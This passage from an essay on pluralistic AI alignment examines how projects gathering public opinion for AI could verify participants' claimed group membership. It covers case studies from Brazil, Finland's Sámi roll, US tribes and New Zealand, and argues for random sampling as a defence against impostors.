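Besides the 850 million people without official documents, Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to a group it wants to silence. A developer who required credentials would hear least from the people pluralistic alignment is supposed to include.

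Others could obtain a credential but might refuse, as many careful respondents did when Pew asked for their names and addresses. Most people cannot check the mathematics behind the privacy guarantee, and they must still show someone a document or have an eye scanned to enroll.

These losses can leave a group's data worse than before, because a personhood check does not test whether people belong to the group they claim. Take the earlier group of 20 real members and 29 impostors, and suppose each impostor is a separate person with one account. A personhood check would reject none of them. If it deterred half of the real members, who have something to fear, but only a tenth of the impostors, who do not, 10 members and 26 impostors would remain, all with valid credentials. The impostors' share of the group would rise from about 60 to 72 per cent.

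## Self-identification and the alternatives to it

A personhood check does not show whether participants belong to the groups they name. To test that, a project must first decide what would make a claim of membership true, which depends on the attribute claimed.

### What a record can settle

Age and citizenship can be checked against government records, such as a passport, without asking people how they see themselves. Some records contain mistakes and some people have no records, but there is still a definite fact about a person's age or citizenship.

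Religious identity rests largely on the believer's own account. Some churches keep baptism registers, but these omit many converts and include people who lost their faith decades ago. Authorities and believers can also disagree about who belongs. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution has classed them as non-Muslims since 1974. A developer takes a side in that dispute whether it accepts an Ahmadi's own answer or defers to the state.

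Documents are a poor guide to gender identity too. Argentina has let adults change their legal sex by declaration since 2012, while Hungary stopped registering such changes in 2020. A participant's answer may differ from their identity card only because of the law in the country that issued it.

Tribal citizenship depends on recognition by others. The Navajo Nation decides who its citizens are, and someone it has not enrolled is not a citizen, even if they sincerely identify as Navajo. Caste in India also depends heavily on others, because families pass it on and neighbours know it. Candidates for reserved jobs and university places prove their caste with a certificate from local officials. In a 1994 case about false tribal certificates, the Supreme Court told states to set up committees to check such documents. The certificates follow legal categories, which can differ from social ones.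 Scheduled Caste status, which covers groups once treated as untouchable, is open only to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Christian from a Scheduled Caste family cannot get the certificate, although neighbours may treat them no differently from their relatives.

Race and ethnicity cause the most trouble, because a person's ancestry, appearance, language and acceptance by other members can point in different directions.

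### The case for taking people at their word

The argument for self-identification is that people know their own identity best. They know what they believe, which language their grandparents spoke at home and how strangers treat them. The argument is close to conclusive for religion and gender identity, because the aim is to record the person's own sense of who they are. It is weaker for descent, because someone who reports a Native American great-grandmother may be repeating a family story that nobody has checked.

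People who know which groups they belong to may still falsely claim membership in another to get a fee, a reserved place or a vote that counts for more. Self-identification is therefore most reliable when a false claim brings no reward, and a project that advertises extra paid places for a minority makes it less reliable.

Another argument for self-identification is that outside judges make mistakes and have done great harm. Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, officials classified people by appearance and reputation. They sometimes assigned members of one family to different races, and a person's assigned race determined where they could live. A developer's staff would have far less power over participants than these officials had, but they would probably also know less about them.

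This premise is weaker when the group itself judges who belongs. Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to determine their own membership according to their customs. If anyone can join by declaration, outsiders can change a group's recorded opinion without its consent. But a group can use this right to exclude people unfairly. In 2007, Cherokee Nation voters removed about 2,800 descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved from citizenship, and a federal court did not confirm the descendants' right to it until 2017.

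Requiring proof of identity can also put people in danger. Rwandan identity cards stated the holder's ethnic group, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsi. A file of people who have proved that they belong to a banned religion would similarly help the government that banned it to identify them. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to collect such files, though this objection is weaker for methods in which the developer never sees the proof.

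Finally, many genuine members have no documents, often because their families hid their identity or fled without papers. The objection is that false claimants displace real members whenever places are limited. In the earlier example, impostors took about 60 of the group's 100 reserved places, along with the fees, and the recruiter would turn away further genuine members because the quota was full. Undocumented members can therefore lose places even when the recruiter doesn't ask for documents.

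Suppose a project requires the earlier group of 20 real members and 29 impostors to show a document that only 8 of the real members have, and one impostor forges it. The impostors' share falls from about 60 to 11 per cent. If 16 of the 20 real members support a principle but only 5 of the 8 with documents do, and the impostor votes against it, measured support is 56 per cent. That is closer to the true 80 per cent than the 33 per cent the project would have measured if it had admitted everyone and all the impostors had voted against. But the check also excludes 12 of the 20 people whose views the project wanted.

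### Brazil's racial quota panels

Brazil first relied on self-declaration for its university quotas and later added people to judge the declarations. Law 12.711 of 2012 reserves half the places at federal universities for students from state schools. Part of that half goes to applicants who declare themselves Black, brown or Indigenous, in proportion to these groups' share of each state's population. Vieira (2025) puts the Black and brown population at 112.7 million, or 55.2 per cent of Brazilians, and reports two sociologists' view that affirmative action has changed the profile of the universities.

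Black and brown Brazilians are such a large group that scattered false claims hardly matter. If 3 per cent of other Brazilians claimed to be Black or brown, they would make up 2.4 per cent of everyone who made that claim. But people have the most reason to lie when competing for the most valuable reserved places. In 2016, the Federal University of Pelotas expelled about two dozen medical students over false racial declarations.

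Universities and public employers responded with panels that look at each candidate and decide whether other people would see them as Black or brown. Brazilians call this heteroidentification, or identification by others. *Heteroidentification Commission at the Federal University of Rondonia* describes one such panel, which confirms applicants' declarations under the 2012 law. Panels generally ignore ancestry because the quotas exist to offset discrimination, which in Brazil is based mostly on appearance. In a 2017 case about federal hiring, the Supreme Court accepted panels as a supplement to self-declaration, provided they respect candidates' dignity and let them contest the outcome. Federal hiring rules from 2018 add that a candidate's declaration prevails if the panel has reasonable doubt.

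Panels often contradict one another. In 2007 the University of Brasília, which then judged applicants by their photographs, accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected the other. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that panels for federal jobs reject candidates whom other panels have recognised, apply different criteria under the same law and leave reserved posts empty. We can't tell from these reports how often panels are wrong. But when two panels disagree about the same person, either one of them is wrong or the category has no clear boundary in that case.

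More explicit criteria might make decisions more consistent, but they bring back the old problem of making race seem like an objective classification. The Brazilian Report describes a school that called its analysis "strictly phenotypical" and considered candidates' skin colour, hair, mouths and noses. A critic in the same article warns that a list like this gives that impression.

Many disputes have ended up in court. Módolo (2026), in *Heteroidentificação na Universidade de São Paulo*, traces the university's panels and their repercussions in the state's courts. In Ministério Público Federal's *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025* (2025), federal prosecutors and public defenders review the panels in a national civil-service exam and treat better procedures for checking declarations as essential to the quotas. Ramos and Jesus (2025), in *Racial Identity and Identification of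 black students at UFMG*, study Black students who had faced a panel and later served on one, and call for policies that take account of the complexity of racial identity.

The panels' workload is growing. A June 2025 law raised the reserved share of federal posts from 20 to 30 per cent and extended the quota to Indigenous people and quilombolas, who are members of communities founded by escaped slaves.

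An AI developer could copy the procedure by video call, but judging participants by appearance is appropriate for only a few questions. It might suit a project on how people who face racism want chatbots to discuss racism. Appearance would reveal little about a participant's religion, language or upbringing, and many people would reasonably refuse to let strangers assess their faces in return for a small fee.

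### The electoral roll of Finland's Sámi Parliament

The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-west Russia. About 10,000 of them live in Finland, where they elect a 21-member parliament that looks after their languages and culture. The authorities must consult this parliament on matters such as land use and mining, so the people on its electoral roll decide who represents the Sámi to the state.

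Under the original act of 1995, voters had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet one of three conditions:

- They, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language.
- They descended from someone listed in an old land, tax or population register as a "mountain, forest or fishing Lapp".
- A parent had been, or could have been, on the roll.

The Sámi Parliament never accepted the register condition, which it considers an indicator of livelihood rather than ethnicity.

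Before the 1999 election, 1,128 people applied to join the Sámi Parliament's electoral roll of about 5,100. The parliament's election committee accepted 100, and successive appeals raised the total to 159. In 2015, 800 people applied and the committee accepted 483, mostly adult children of registered voters. Of those rejected, 182 appealed to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court, which applied the same statute as the Sámi institutions but ruled in favor of 93 of them.

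Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the court had replaced the legal conditions with an "overall consideration" of how strongly each person felt Sámi (*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4) of the Optional Protocol*, 2019). In one ruling, the court agreed that a woman met none of the conditions but admitted her for her devotion to Sámi language and culture. It also admitted one of two siblings with the same family history and rejected the other. Sanila-Aikio said their cases differed only in how the siblings described their identity.

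The committee found that Finland had violated her right to political participation, read together with the rights of minorities. It reasoned that Indigenous people exercise some political rights collectively, so diluting the group's vote can harm every member. Rules on who may vote need reasonable and objective criteria, and the committee found that the court had departed from them. The next day it found another violation in a parallel complaint from Klemetti Näkkäläjärvi, a former president of the Sámi Parliament, and others (*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4) of the Optional Protocol*, 2018). It published both decisions in 2019.

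Finland had received conflicting advice. In 2009 another UN body, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, called the Finnish definition of a Sámi too restrictive. The court took this into account in 2011, but in 2012 the committee objected that the court had given too little weight to the Sámi people's right to determine their own membership.

The 93 new voters made up less than 2 per cent of the roll, and their effect is uncertain. Sanila-Aikio estimated that changes to the roll had decided at least two of the 21 seats, but acknowledged that the secret ballot makes this speculative. An opinion attached to the decision mentions 512,000 people who could join the roll. That number is an estimate of the living descendants of people in the old tax registers, and only hundreds have applied.

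The facts about the 93 are also in dispute. The committee believed that most had met none of the objective conditions, but it had no official translation of the rulings. Scholars who have read the rulings in Finnish say that every applicant had offered evidence for at least one condition, often an archive record of an ancestor. The candidate who won the most votes in 2015 and again in 2019 had joined the roll by court order in 2011, so many Sámi voters evidently accepted someone whom Sámi institutions had rejected.

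Before the 2023 election, the Sámi Parliament's executive board and election committee relied on the UN decisions to exclude voters whom the court had admitted to the electoral roll. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026), the exclusion of nearly 70 people was unlawful because the earlier court rulings were final. The exclusion had affected the result, so the court ordered a repeat election, held in 2024. The ombudsman's office considered the conduct less blameworthy because both bodies had relied on international recommendations and the court had since changed its own interpretation.

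Finland's national parliament voted 150 to 27 in June 2025 for a reform that removes the register condition. As a compromise, according to The Barents Observer (2024), the reform extends the language condition to great-grandparents. Applicants can now qualify through any of 15 people (themselves, two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents) instead of seven. A new independent board hears appeals, and cases can reach the Supreme Administrative Court only with the court's permission.

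The reformed act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki saamelaiskäräjistä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), also limits the parental condition to parents registered for elections from 2027 onwards. People on the previous roll don't need to reapply, but they stay on it only if they meet the new conditions. According to the Parliament of Finland's summary of the government's proposal, the conditions concern who may join the electoral roll, not who is Sámi in general. A developer could likewise set rules for who may join a panel without ruling on anyone's identity.

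The eight-page application form for the electoral roll for the 2027 Sámi Parliament election, Saamelaiskäräjät's *Hakemus merkitsemisestä vuoden 2027 saamelaiskäräjävaalien vaaliluetteloon* (2026), has a question on whether the applicant considers themselves Sámi and spaces for the names, birth dates and first languages of three generations of ancestors. Applicants must attach reliable evidence of the language claim, such as papers proving the family link and the ancestor's mother tongue. Under the act, anyone may inspect, but not copy, the roll and the documents behind it for ten working days. This gives other members a chance to spot a false claim, but it also opens each applicant's family history to the public.

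One respondent on Lausuntopalvelu.fi (2026), the Finnish government's consultation website, objects to the new rules on the grounds that nobody has defined "reliable" evidence and that even linguists consider it impossible to establish whether someone learned Sámi as a first language. The respondent also accuses the election committee of a conflict of interest. The Sámi Parliament appoints the committee, which decides who may vote for the next Sámi Parliament.

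Applications closed on 30 September 2026, and the committee has until the end of December to confirm the roll. Until it does, no one can count how many people the new conditions have admitted or removed.

### American Indian identity and tribal enrolment

The US census relies on self-report. In 2020, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, compared with 5.2 million in 2010. Births cannot explain an 87 per cent rise in ten years. The Census Bureau attributed much of the increase to a redesigned question with more room for written answers and to new ways of coding them.

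Tribal enrolment records citizenship rather than self-identification. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, and each sets its own citizenship rules. Cherokee Nation requires a direct ancestor on the Dawes Rolls, lists that federal officials compiled around 1900. The Navajo Nation requires at least one-quarter Navajo ancestry. About 1.5 million people identified as Cherokee in the 2020 census, alone or in combination with other groups, but the three federally recognised Cherokee tribes together had fewer than half a million citizens.

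At least two-thirds of self-declared Cherokee were therefore not citizens of a Cherokee tribe, but most of them could have been answering honestly. The census asked about origins, so someone with one distant Cherokee ancestor could truthfully answer "Cherokee". Enrolment rules can also exclude people whose ancestry is entirely Native. A child whose eight great-grandparents came from eight different tribes could not enrol in any of them if each required one-quarter ancestry from that tribe.

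The official category is moving further from tribal citizenship. A 2024 revision of the federal definition dropped the requirement that a person "maintains tribal affiliation or community attachment".

If an AI project collecting opinions offers only a box for "American Indian", most of the people who tick it may not be citizens of any tribe. The project could also ask whether participants are enrolled and in which tribe. The answers would still be self-declared, but analysts could check whether participants who say they are enrolled hold different views, and a tribe could confirm a participant's enrolment with their consent.

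### New Zealand's Māori roll

In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent choose between the general roll and the Māori roll, whose voters elect members of parliament from seven Māori electorates. The Electoral Commission (2023) explains that the law does not let people self-identify as Māori for this purpose. They must be "a person of the Māori race of New Zealand" or a descendant of one. However, the enrolment form asks about descent as a yes/no question, so the usual evidence of ancestry is the voter's own statement. Anyone who leaves the question blank counts as not being of Māori descent.

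According to the Electoral Commission's *17,000 Māori voters change rolls* (2026), 565,092 voters of Māori descent were enrolled on 6 August 2026. Of these, 309,601 (55 per cent) were on the Māori roll and 255,491 were on the general roll. A developer who used the Māori roll as a list of Māori voters would miss nearly half of them. Descent does not match identity exactly either. In the 2023 census, about 978,000 people reported Māori descent, but only about 887,000 gave Māori as an ethnic group.

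Such a light check is easier to defend because a false claim gains little. A voter has one electorate vote and one party vote on either roll. The number of Māori electorates also depends on census and enrolment figures, according to the Electoral Commission, so a small group of voters cannot keep the influence of a large one. By contrast, under the aggregation rules that give every group equal weight, participants multiply their influence by joining a small group.

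A false claimant could still move their vote to a close contest. In 2023, the Māori electorate of Tāmaki Makaurau was won by 42 votes. In the first four months or so of the 2026 enrolment period, 1,242 people moved onto the Māori roll there and 988 moved off it, presumably almost all of them legitimately. To limit tactical moves, the law bars voters from changing rolls in the three months before an election, but people enrolling for the first time could choose a roll until 25 October for the election on 7 November.

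AI projects could similarly ask participants to state their groups before they learn which groups the project lacks or how it will weight each group. Participants would then have less reason to adjust their answers.

### Four options for AI projects

Developers have options between accepting every declaration of identity and requiring something as demanding as the Sámi application form. The main options differ in which errors they lead to and in who gains power over participants.

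| Option | False claims it can stop | Genuine members it may lose | Who learns what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated declarations | careless or random ones | people whose identity or wording changes | the recruiter sees answers over time | the participant, then the analyst |
| Attestation by members | those from people with no contacts in the group | isolated members and dissenters | the people vouching learn who wants to take part | existing members |
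| Credential for one attribute | those from people missing from the issuer's records | people the issuer does not recognise | the issuer knows the person, the project sees only the attribute | the issuer |
| Collection run by the community | those from people unknown to its organisers | members who live elsewhere or oppose the leaders | the community organisation holds the records | the community organisation |

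### Asking again

The cheapest option is to ask about group membership several times, for instance at registration and again some months later, without revealing which answer qualifies. In the group with 20 real members and 29 impostors, suppose 20 of the impostors ticked the box carelessly and 4 of them do so again. The other 9 lied deliberately and repeat the lie, while 18 real members give the same answer as before. If the project keeps only people who answered consistently, 18 real members and 13 impostors remain, including all 9 deliberate liars, and the impostors' share falls from about 60 to 42 per cent.

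Honest people also change their answers. In *Joining, Leaving, and Staying in the American Indian/Alaska Native Race Category Between 2000 and 2010* (2016), Liebler, Bhaskar and Porter linked answers from two censuses for 3.1 million people. Many had joined or left the category, especially people who reported several races or were Hispanic. Joiners and leavers were similar in number and characteristics, so much of the movement doesn't show in the totals.

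Deleting everyone who changes their answer would remove people with mixed or developing identities, whose views may differ from those of other members. Analysts can instead compare the group's results with and without the people who changed their answers. A large difference would be a reason to investigate before reporting a single figure for the group.

### Attestation by members

An attestation is a statement by other people or an institution that someone belongs to a group. A congregation could confirm that a participant attends its services, or several known members could vouch for a newcomer. Attestation uses knowledge that developers don't have and allows people without documents to qualify.

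The previous section described how three dishonest participants could vouch for any number of fakes. Limits on vouching prevent this. Suppose a project starts with 20 confirmed members, requires three of them to vouch for each newcomer, lets each member vouch for at most five people and does not let newcomers vouch. If d of the original members are dishonest, they can vouch 5d times and admit at most 5d/3 impostors. Three dishonest members could therefore admit five impostors, and it would take eight to admit 13. The limit also restricts honest growth, because all 20 members can admit only 33 newcomers in total.

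Attestation can also distort the measure of a group's opinion without admitting any impostors. Suppose 16 of 20 real members support a principle. Fifteen are on good terms with the group's leaders, and 14 of those support it. The other five have fallen out with the leaders, and only two of them support it. If the leaders vouch only for the 15, measured support rises from 80 to 93 per cent. Women who disagree with their clergy and gay members of conservative congregations are among those most likely to be left out this way.

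Letting several unconnected people or organisations vouch for participants would make it harder for one faction to control who takes part. To protect privacy, an organisation could give its members single-use codes. The developer would see a code but no name, and the organisation would know who received each code but not how they answered. This protection fails if the two compare records, so the developer would have to keep the link between codes and answers secret or never store it.

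### A credential for one attribute

A digital credential can use the techniques from the previous section to prove one fact, such as being over 65 or a citizen of a particular tribe, without revealing the holder's name. This works for attributes that a record can establish. A tribe could issue credentials to its citizens and keep control of its membership rules, and the developer would never hold the genealogical records used to verify citizenship.

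Credentials work badly for religion and gender identity because often no suitable issuer exists. For a persecuted group, the issuer may be the greatest danger. If only members of a minority religion apply for a credential that proves their religion, the issuer ends up with a list of members, which is what the participants feared. Issuing everyone a credential that covers many attributes would avoid singling out applicants, but a state or company would first have to record everyone's religion.

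Proof of membership alone does not stop one person from taking part twice, so the credential would also have to generate a single pseudonym per holder for each project. Holders can lend it to others, as they can a personhood credential, and it offers little anonymity to members of very small groups.

### Collection run by the community

The community can also collect the answers itself. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and activists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). These principles require that a people benefit from the use of its data and have a say over that use, and that those who work with the data be accountable for how they treat the people it describes.

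For an AI project, this could mean that a community organisation chooses the questions, recruits participants and keeps the individual records. The organisation and the developer would agree which results the developer receives and what it may use them for. Several of the projects in the first section instead published individual answers in open datasets.

Some organisations already collect data in this way. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud to help it build speech recognition for the Māori language. About 2,500 people signed up and recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings. Gathering values would be more contentious than recording phrases, but Te Hiku's results suggest that a trusted organisation can quickly reach people who are scarce on paid survey sites.

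Local organisers may recognise an impostor whom outside tests would miss, but they may not know members who have moved away. Canada's First Nations Regional Health Survey, which First Nations run themselves, covers reserves and northern communities and leaves out First Nations people in cities. A developer who receives only group totals cannot check for duplicate or automated answers and has to trust the organisation to do so.

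Finland's experience shows that a group may not have one obvious representative. The Sámi Parliament is elected and has a legal mandate, yet its members and voters still disagree about who belongs. A developer choosing among less formal organisations would be choosing between factions, perhaps without realising it. The community's authority is also limited in practice, because it can refuse to provide more data but cannot easily remove the influence of its earlier data from a trained model.

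### Checking a sample of the claims

A project need not verify every participant to estimate how many claims are false. It could ask a trusted organisation to check a random sample of declared members and correct the result for the whole group. If M is measured support, s the share of impostors and q the impostors' level of support, rearranging the earlier formula gives the real members' support:

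m = (M − sq) / (1 − s)

In the earlier example, M was 44 per cent, s about 60 per cent and q 20 per cent. The formula gives (0.44 − 0.12)/0.4, or 80 per cent, the true figure. This method means far fewer people are checked, and those who lack documents can still take part. But the project needs a reasonable estimate of q, which it could get from the participants who fail the check if there are enough of them. It also needs people to cooperate, and genuine members may refuse for the same reasons that careful respondents withheld their names from Pew.

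For the smallest groups, the correction is too uncertain to use. If a project checks 15 of the 49 declared members and finds 9 impostors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the impostor share runs from about 32 to 84 per cent. The formula puts real members' support at 55 per cent with the lower figure and at an impossible level, above 100 per cent, with the higher one. A project could get a useful estimate by sampling a group of several hundred, but it would have to check nearly everyone in a group of 49.

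## Choosing participants by lot

In a probability sample, the project draws names, addresses or phone numbers at random and admits only the people selected this way, so an attacker cannot choose to take part. Identity checks, by contrast, screen people who have already come forward.

### How many seats a conspiracy can expect

Suppose a project fills k seats by lot from N adults, n of whom belong to a conspiracy. Each seat has an n/N chance of going to a conspirator, so the conspirators can expect nk/N seats. If 5,000 of 50 million adults are conspirators and the project fills 1,000 seats, the expected number is 0.1, and about nine draws in ten would pick no conspirators. In an open call that accepts the first 1,000 volunteers, the same 5,000 people could take every seat.

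This assumes that everyone invited accepts. In practice most people ignore invitations, but conspirators would accept them. If 3 per cent of ordinary invitees and every invited conspirator accept, the project has to send about 33,000 invitations to fill its seats, and about 3 conspirators get in.

| Ordinary invitees who accept | Invitations needed for 1,000 seats | Conspirators expected |
|---|---|---|
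| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 33,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 910,000 | 91 |

A lottery becomes more like an open call as fewer of the people invited accept, but it still gives strong protection when only 3 per cent do. The earlier group of 20 needed 13 false votes to reverse its majority, and the chance of drawing 13 or more conspirators is about 1 in 20,000. To get 13 seats on average, the conspiracy would need 19,500 members, all willing to lie and keep the plan secret.

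### Recruiting by post

Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes Pew's annual survey, which other pollsters use to check their own samples. The survey firm SSRS drew 19,860 households from the US Postal Service's list of addresses and sent each a letter with two visible $1 bills, a web address and a password. If a household had several adults, the letter asked the one with the next birthday to answer. Households that did not respond got reminders, then a paper questionnaire with a $5 bill. Everyone who finished received another $10.

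The survey ran from January to June 2026 and drew 5,511 responses, a response rate of 30 per cent. Morris (2026), in *Non-voters lean Democratic again*, says this is 20 to 30 times the rate of a typical poll. About 55 per cent of respondents answered on paper or by phone, so a project that accepted only online answers would probably have lost most of them.

The cash payments come to roughly $174,000, or just over $31 per response, not counting printing, postage and staff. A large AI company could afford that. If each of the 5,511 people had compared AI responses to 20 prompts, they would have produced about 110,000 comparisons, nearly half as many as Community Alignment contains. But this would take each person much longer than a short questionnaire, so the pay would have to be higher and fewer people would probably take part.

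Pew's panel spreads the cost of recruitment over many surveys, but it loses people at every stage. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for two surveys in early 2026 reports that 12 per cent of households responded to the recruitment survey, 74 per cent of the respondents Pew invited agreed to join, and 40 per cent of those were still active. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for an August survey reports that 92 per cent of the panellists sampled took part, but the cumulative response rate was 3 per cent. The 3 per cent in the conspiracy example is therefore realistic for a high-quality panel.

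Recruitment by post also discourages people who are only after the money. They cannot sign up themselves, and each password admits one response, so answering fifty times would take fifty letters. Pew's panel gave a far more plausible result on the Holocaust question than an opt-in poll did, which suggests that few bogus respondents get in. Pew also removed only two of 8,514 respondents from its January survey for careless answering, but this is weaker evidence because the checks looked only for people who skipped questions or repeatedly chose the first or last answer, and many bogus respondents do neither.

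A letter can still end up with the wrong person. The birthday rule is meant to make the choice within a household random, but the most opinionated adult can answer instead. An attacker could also offer to buy invitations that people would otherwise throw away, and many are available because only 3 per cent are accepted. If the list comes from a population register, organisers can ask participants to prove that they are the person who was drawn. They cannot do this with the American postal list, which contains addresses without names.

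### Too few members of small groups

A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population gets about 20 of 1,000 seats. If half of those 20 people support a principle, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 percentage points, so true support in the group could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. A few conspirators can also shift the result for a group this small more than the result for the whole sample. If 16 of the group's 20 real members supported a principle, and the three conspirators in the example falsely claimed to belong to the group and opposed it, measured support would fall from 80 to about 70 per cent.

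Even large surveys have wide margins of error for small groups. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the whole sample, 5.5 for its 554 Black respondents and 8.5 for its 230 Asian respondents. For a group that fills 2 per cent of seats, reducing the margin to 10 points would take 96 members, and therefore about 4,800 seats. At Pew's rates, getting that many responses would take about $150,000 in cash.

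The cheaper remedy is oversampling, which means giving members of a small group a higher chance of selection and then reducing their weight in the overall results. Pew's reference survey does this by neighbourhood. Areas where at least three-quarters of residents are Hispanic and at least 65 per cent have no education beyond high school contain 1.4 per cent of addresses, but received 9.5 per cent of the letters. People cannot raise their chances by lying, because selection depends on where they live. But the method suits only groups that live close together, and respondents still state their own ethnicity. Uneven weights also reduce precision. After weighting, the survey's 5,511 responses are about as informative as 2,994 from a simple random sample.

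Recruiters for scattered groups have to rely on what people have said about themselves. In March 2026, Pew invited every Muslim, Jewish and non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel to one survey, so anyone who had falsely claimed one of these identities was invited too. Pew also pays panellists between $5 and $20 depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach, so a false claim could earn someone more if people knew the rates. Oversampling a group this way narrows the margin of error, as any increase in sample size does, but doesn't change the share of impostors.

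Another remedy is to draw from a membership list, such as a tribal roll or a congregation's register. This excludes people who merely claim to belong, but whoever maintains the list can add supporters or leave out critics before the draw, and choosing names at random won't correct that bias. Lists also miss members who never registered, as New Zealand's Māori roll does.

Referral chains reach people who aren't on any list. Researchers start with a few known members, give each a small number of coupons to pass on to other members, and do the same with everyone who joins. With five starting members and three coupons per person, a study has 605 participants after four rounds if every coupon brings in someone new. Referral payments give people a reason to pose as members and recruit other impostors. One impostor who enters in the first round and passes coupons only to other impostors can account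 for 40 of the 605 participants.

The usual correction gives impostors another way to influence the results. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give less weight to those who report knowing many other members. An impostor who claims to know two members then counts five times as much as an honest person who reports ten.

### Where no list of residents exists

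A random draw needs a list that covers nearly everyone. The American postal list covers an estimated 90 to 98 per cent of the population. Germany has good population registers, but each municipality keeps its own. According to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Losverfahren*, organisers of a 2019 citizens' assembly on democracy drew 98 municipalities, but only 76 supplied data. Of the 4,362 people they then drew, 250 agreed to take part. University graduates made up 35 per cent of participants against a target of 18, while people with only the most basic school-leaving certificate made up 7 per cent against a target of 30.

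Many countries have neither a reliable register nor a complete list of addresses. Survey teams there often draw small areas from census maps and send interviewers to households selected by a fixed walking rule. This method depends on a recent census and on interviewers who do not invent interviews. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, largely because the relative size of its religious communities is politically sensitive. A developer who wanted to represent those communities' views in proportion to their size would have no current official figures to use.

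Choosing phone numbers at random avoids the need for a list, but someone with two numbers has twice the chance of an invitation. An organisation that controls thousands of numbers before the draw has thousands of chances, which is in effect a sybil attack.

### Consultations on AI that used a lottery

Several public bodies and universities have invited people at random to give their views on AI, mostly through citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen residents study a question for several days and then make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of recruitment, for an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) covers an assembly in Washington state on local government's use of AI, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for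 local government* explains how that assembly's organisers invited people. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* describes an assembly on care and old age in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Participedia records that Taiwan's government texted random numbers to recruit people for a day of online discussion about AI and false information.

| Consultation | Random invitations | People who volunteered or gave valid replies | Participants |
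|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | letters to 7,000 addresses from the Federal Statistical Office | 177 | 40 |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 15,000 letters, using voter and tax records | not reported | 29 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, April to June 2026 | 5,000 residents aged 16 and over | not reported | 80 |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 200,000 text messages | 1,760 | 447 |

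In Switzerland 2.5 per cent of the people invited volunteered. In Taiwan under 1 per cent of the phone numbers produced a valid reply, though some may not have been in use. In the earlier example, conspirators would get about 4 of every 1,000 seats at the Swiss rate and about 11 at the Taiwanese rate.

The Snohomish organisers also handed out about 250 letters through social services and care providers, to reach people without permanent addresses. This made the assembly more inclusive, but it gave those providers some say over who was invited. In Taiwan, 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Tang, then digital minister, that participants mirrored the population in occupation as well as gender, education and residence.

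A single vote can decide the outcome in a small assembly. In Snohomish, recommendations needed 80 per cent support to pass. A recommendation against using AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79 per cent, or 23 of 29 votes, so it would have passed with one more. If one adult in 10,000 were a conspirator and 3 per cent of ordinary invitees accepted, the chance of having at least one conspirator among 29 members would be roughly one in ten. That person could also spend three weekends trying to persuade the others.

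AI companies have mostly taken part in deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject with experts and one another, and answers again. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, held in partnership with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies. A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI regulation, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The announcement of the AI agents forum and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* both call the forum's samples nationally representative, but neither explains how the organisers found participants, so the samples may only have met quotas.

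### Quotas after the draw

People who accept a random invitation differ from those who decline, so assembly organisers usually ask volunteers about their age, education and other attributes, and then draw a panel that meets quotas. In the Swiss assembly, 44 per cent of the people who answered the initial questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49 per cent of those willing to attend. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second. The final draw reduced the university-educated share to 37.5 per cent, below that of the questionnaire respondents, but raised the share on the right only to 8 per cent.

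Demographic quotas may not correct for enthusiasm about the topic. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Micha, 2026) found that panels balanced on demographics and politics matched volunteers' levels of climate concern no better than panels drawn without quotas. An assembly on AI might therefore need a quota for attitudes to AI, but people can fake an attitude even more easily than an ethnicity, and nobody can check it.

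A quota on a self-declared attribute gives people a reason to lie. Suppose 200 people volunteer for 40 seats, 8 of which are reserved for people who left school early, and only 8 such people volunteer. Each of them is certain of a seat, while the other 192 volunteers each have a 17 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining 32. If one of the 192 claims to have left school early, their chance rises to 89 per cent. With ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions, the lie would raise it only from about 2 to 10 per cent, so inviting more people is a simple defence.

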